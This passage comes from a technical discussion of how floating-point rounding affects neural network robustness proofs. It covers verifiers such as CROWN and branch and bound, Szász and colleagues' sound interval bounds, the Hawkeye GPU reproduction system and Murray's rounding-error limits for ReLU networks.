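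A PyTorch-based proof with a comfortable margin is therefore good evidence about a network that the user trained, but not a guarantee. It is much weaker evidence about a network from an untrusted supplier. Loose bounds give some accidental protection, as CROWN's did, but branch and bound can reduce this protection by splitting a problem until the proof only just succeeds. Jia and Rinard also warn against relying on a proof for a slightly larger ε, because an attacker can build a network in which rounding matters far more than usual.

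A user who needs a guarantee has to fix the number format and the order of operations, and then use a verifier that covers both. Szász and colleagues show that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the verifier follows the network's order of operations and accounts for its precision and rounding. *Hawkeye*, a system that exactly reproduces the matrix products of several NVIDIA GPU generations on a CPU, could help determine that order. The user would also have to keep settings such as the batch size fixed, since changing them can change the order.

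Another option is to combine a polyhedral proof with a separate limit on rounding error. If a verifier with safe arithmetic proves that the real-number margin is at least 0.1 throughout a region, and rounding can change it by at most 0.01, the deployed network's margin is at least 0.09. Murray's formulas provide such a limit for fully connected ReLU networks. They do not yet cover networks such as ResNet34 and ResNet50, because residual connections would require further terms.
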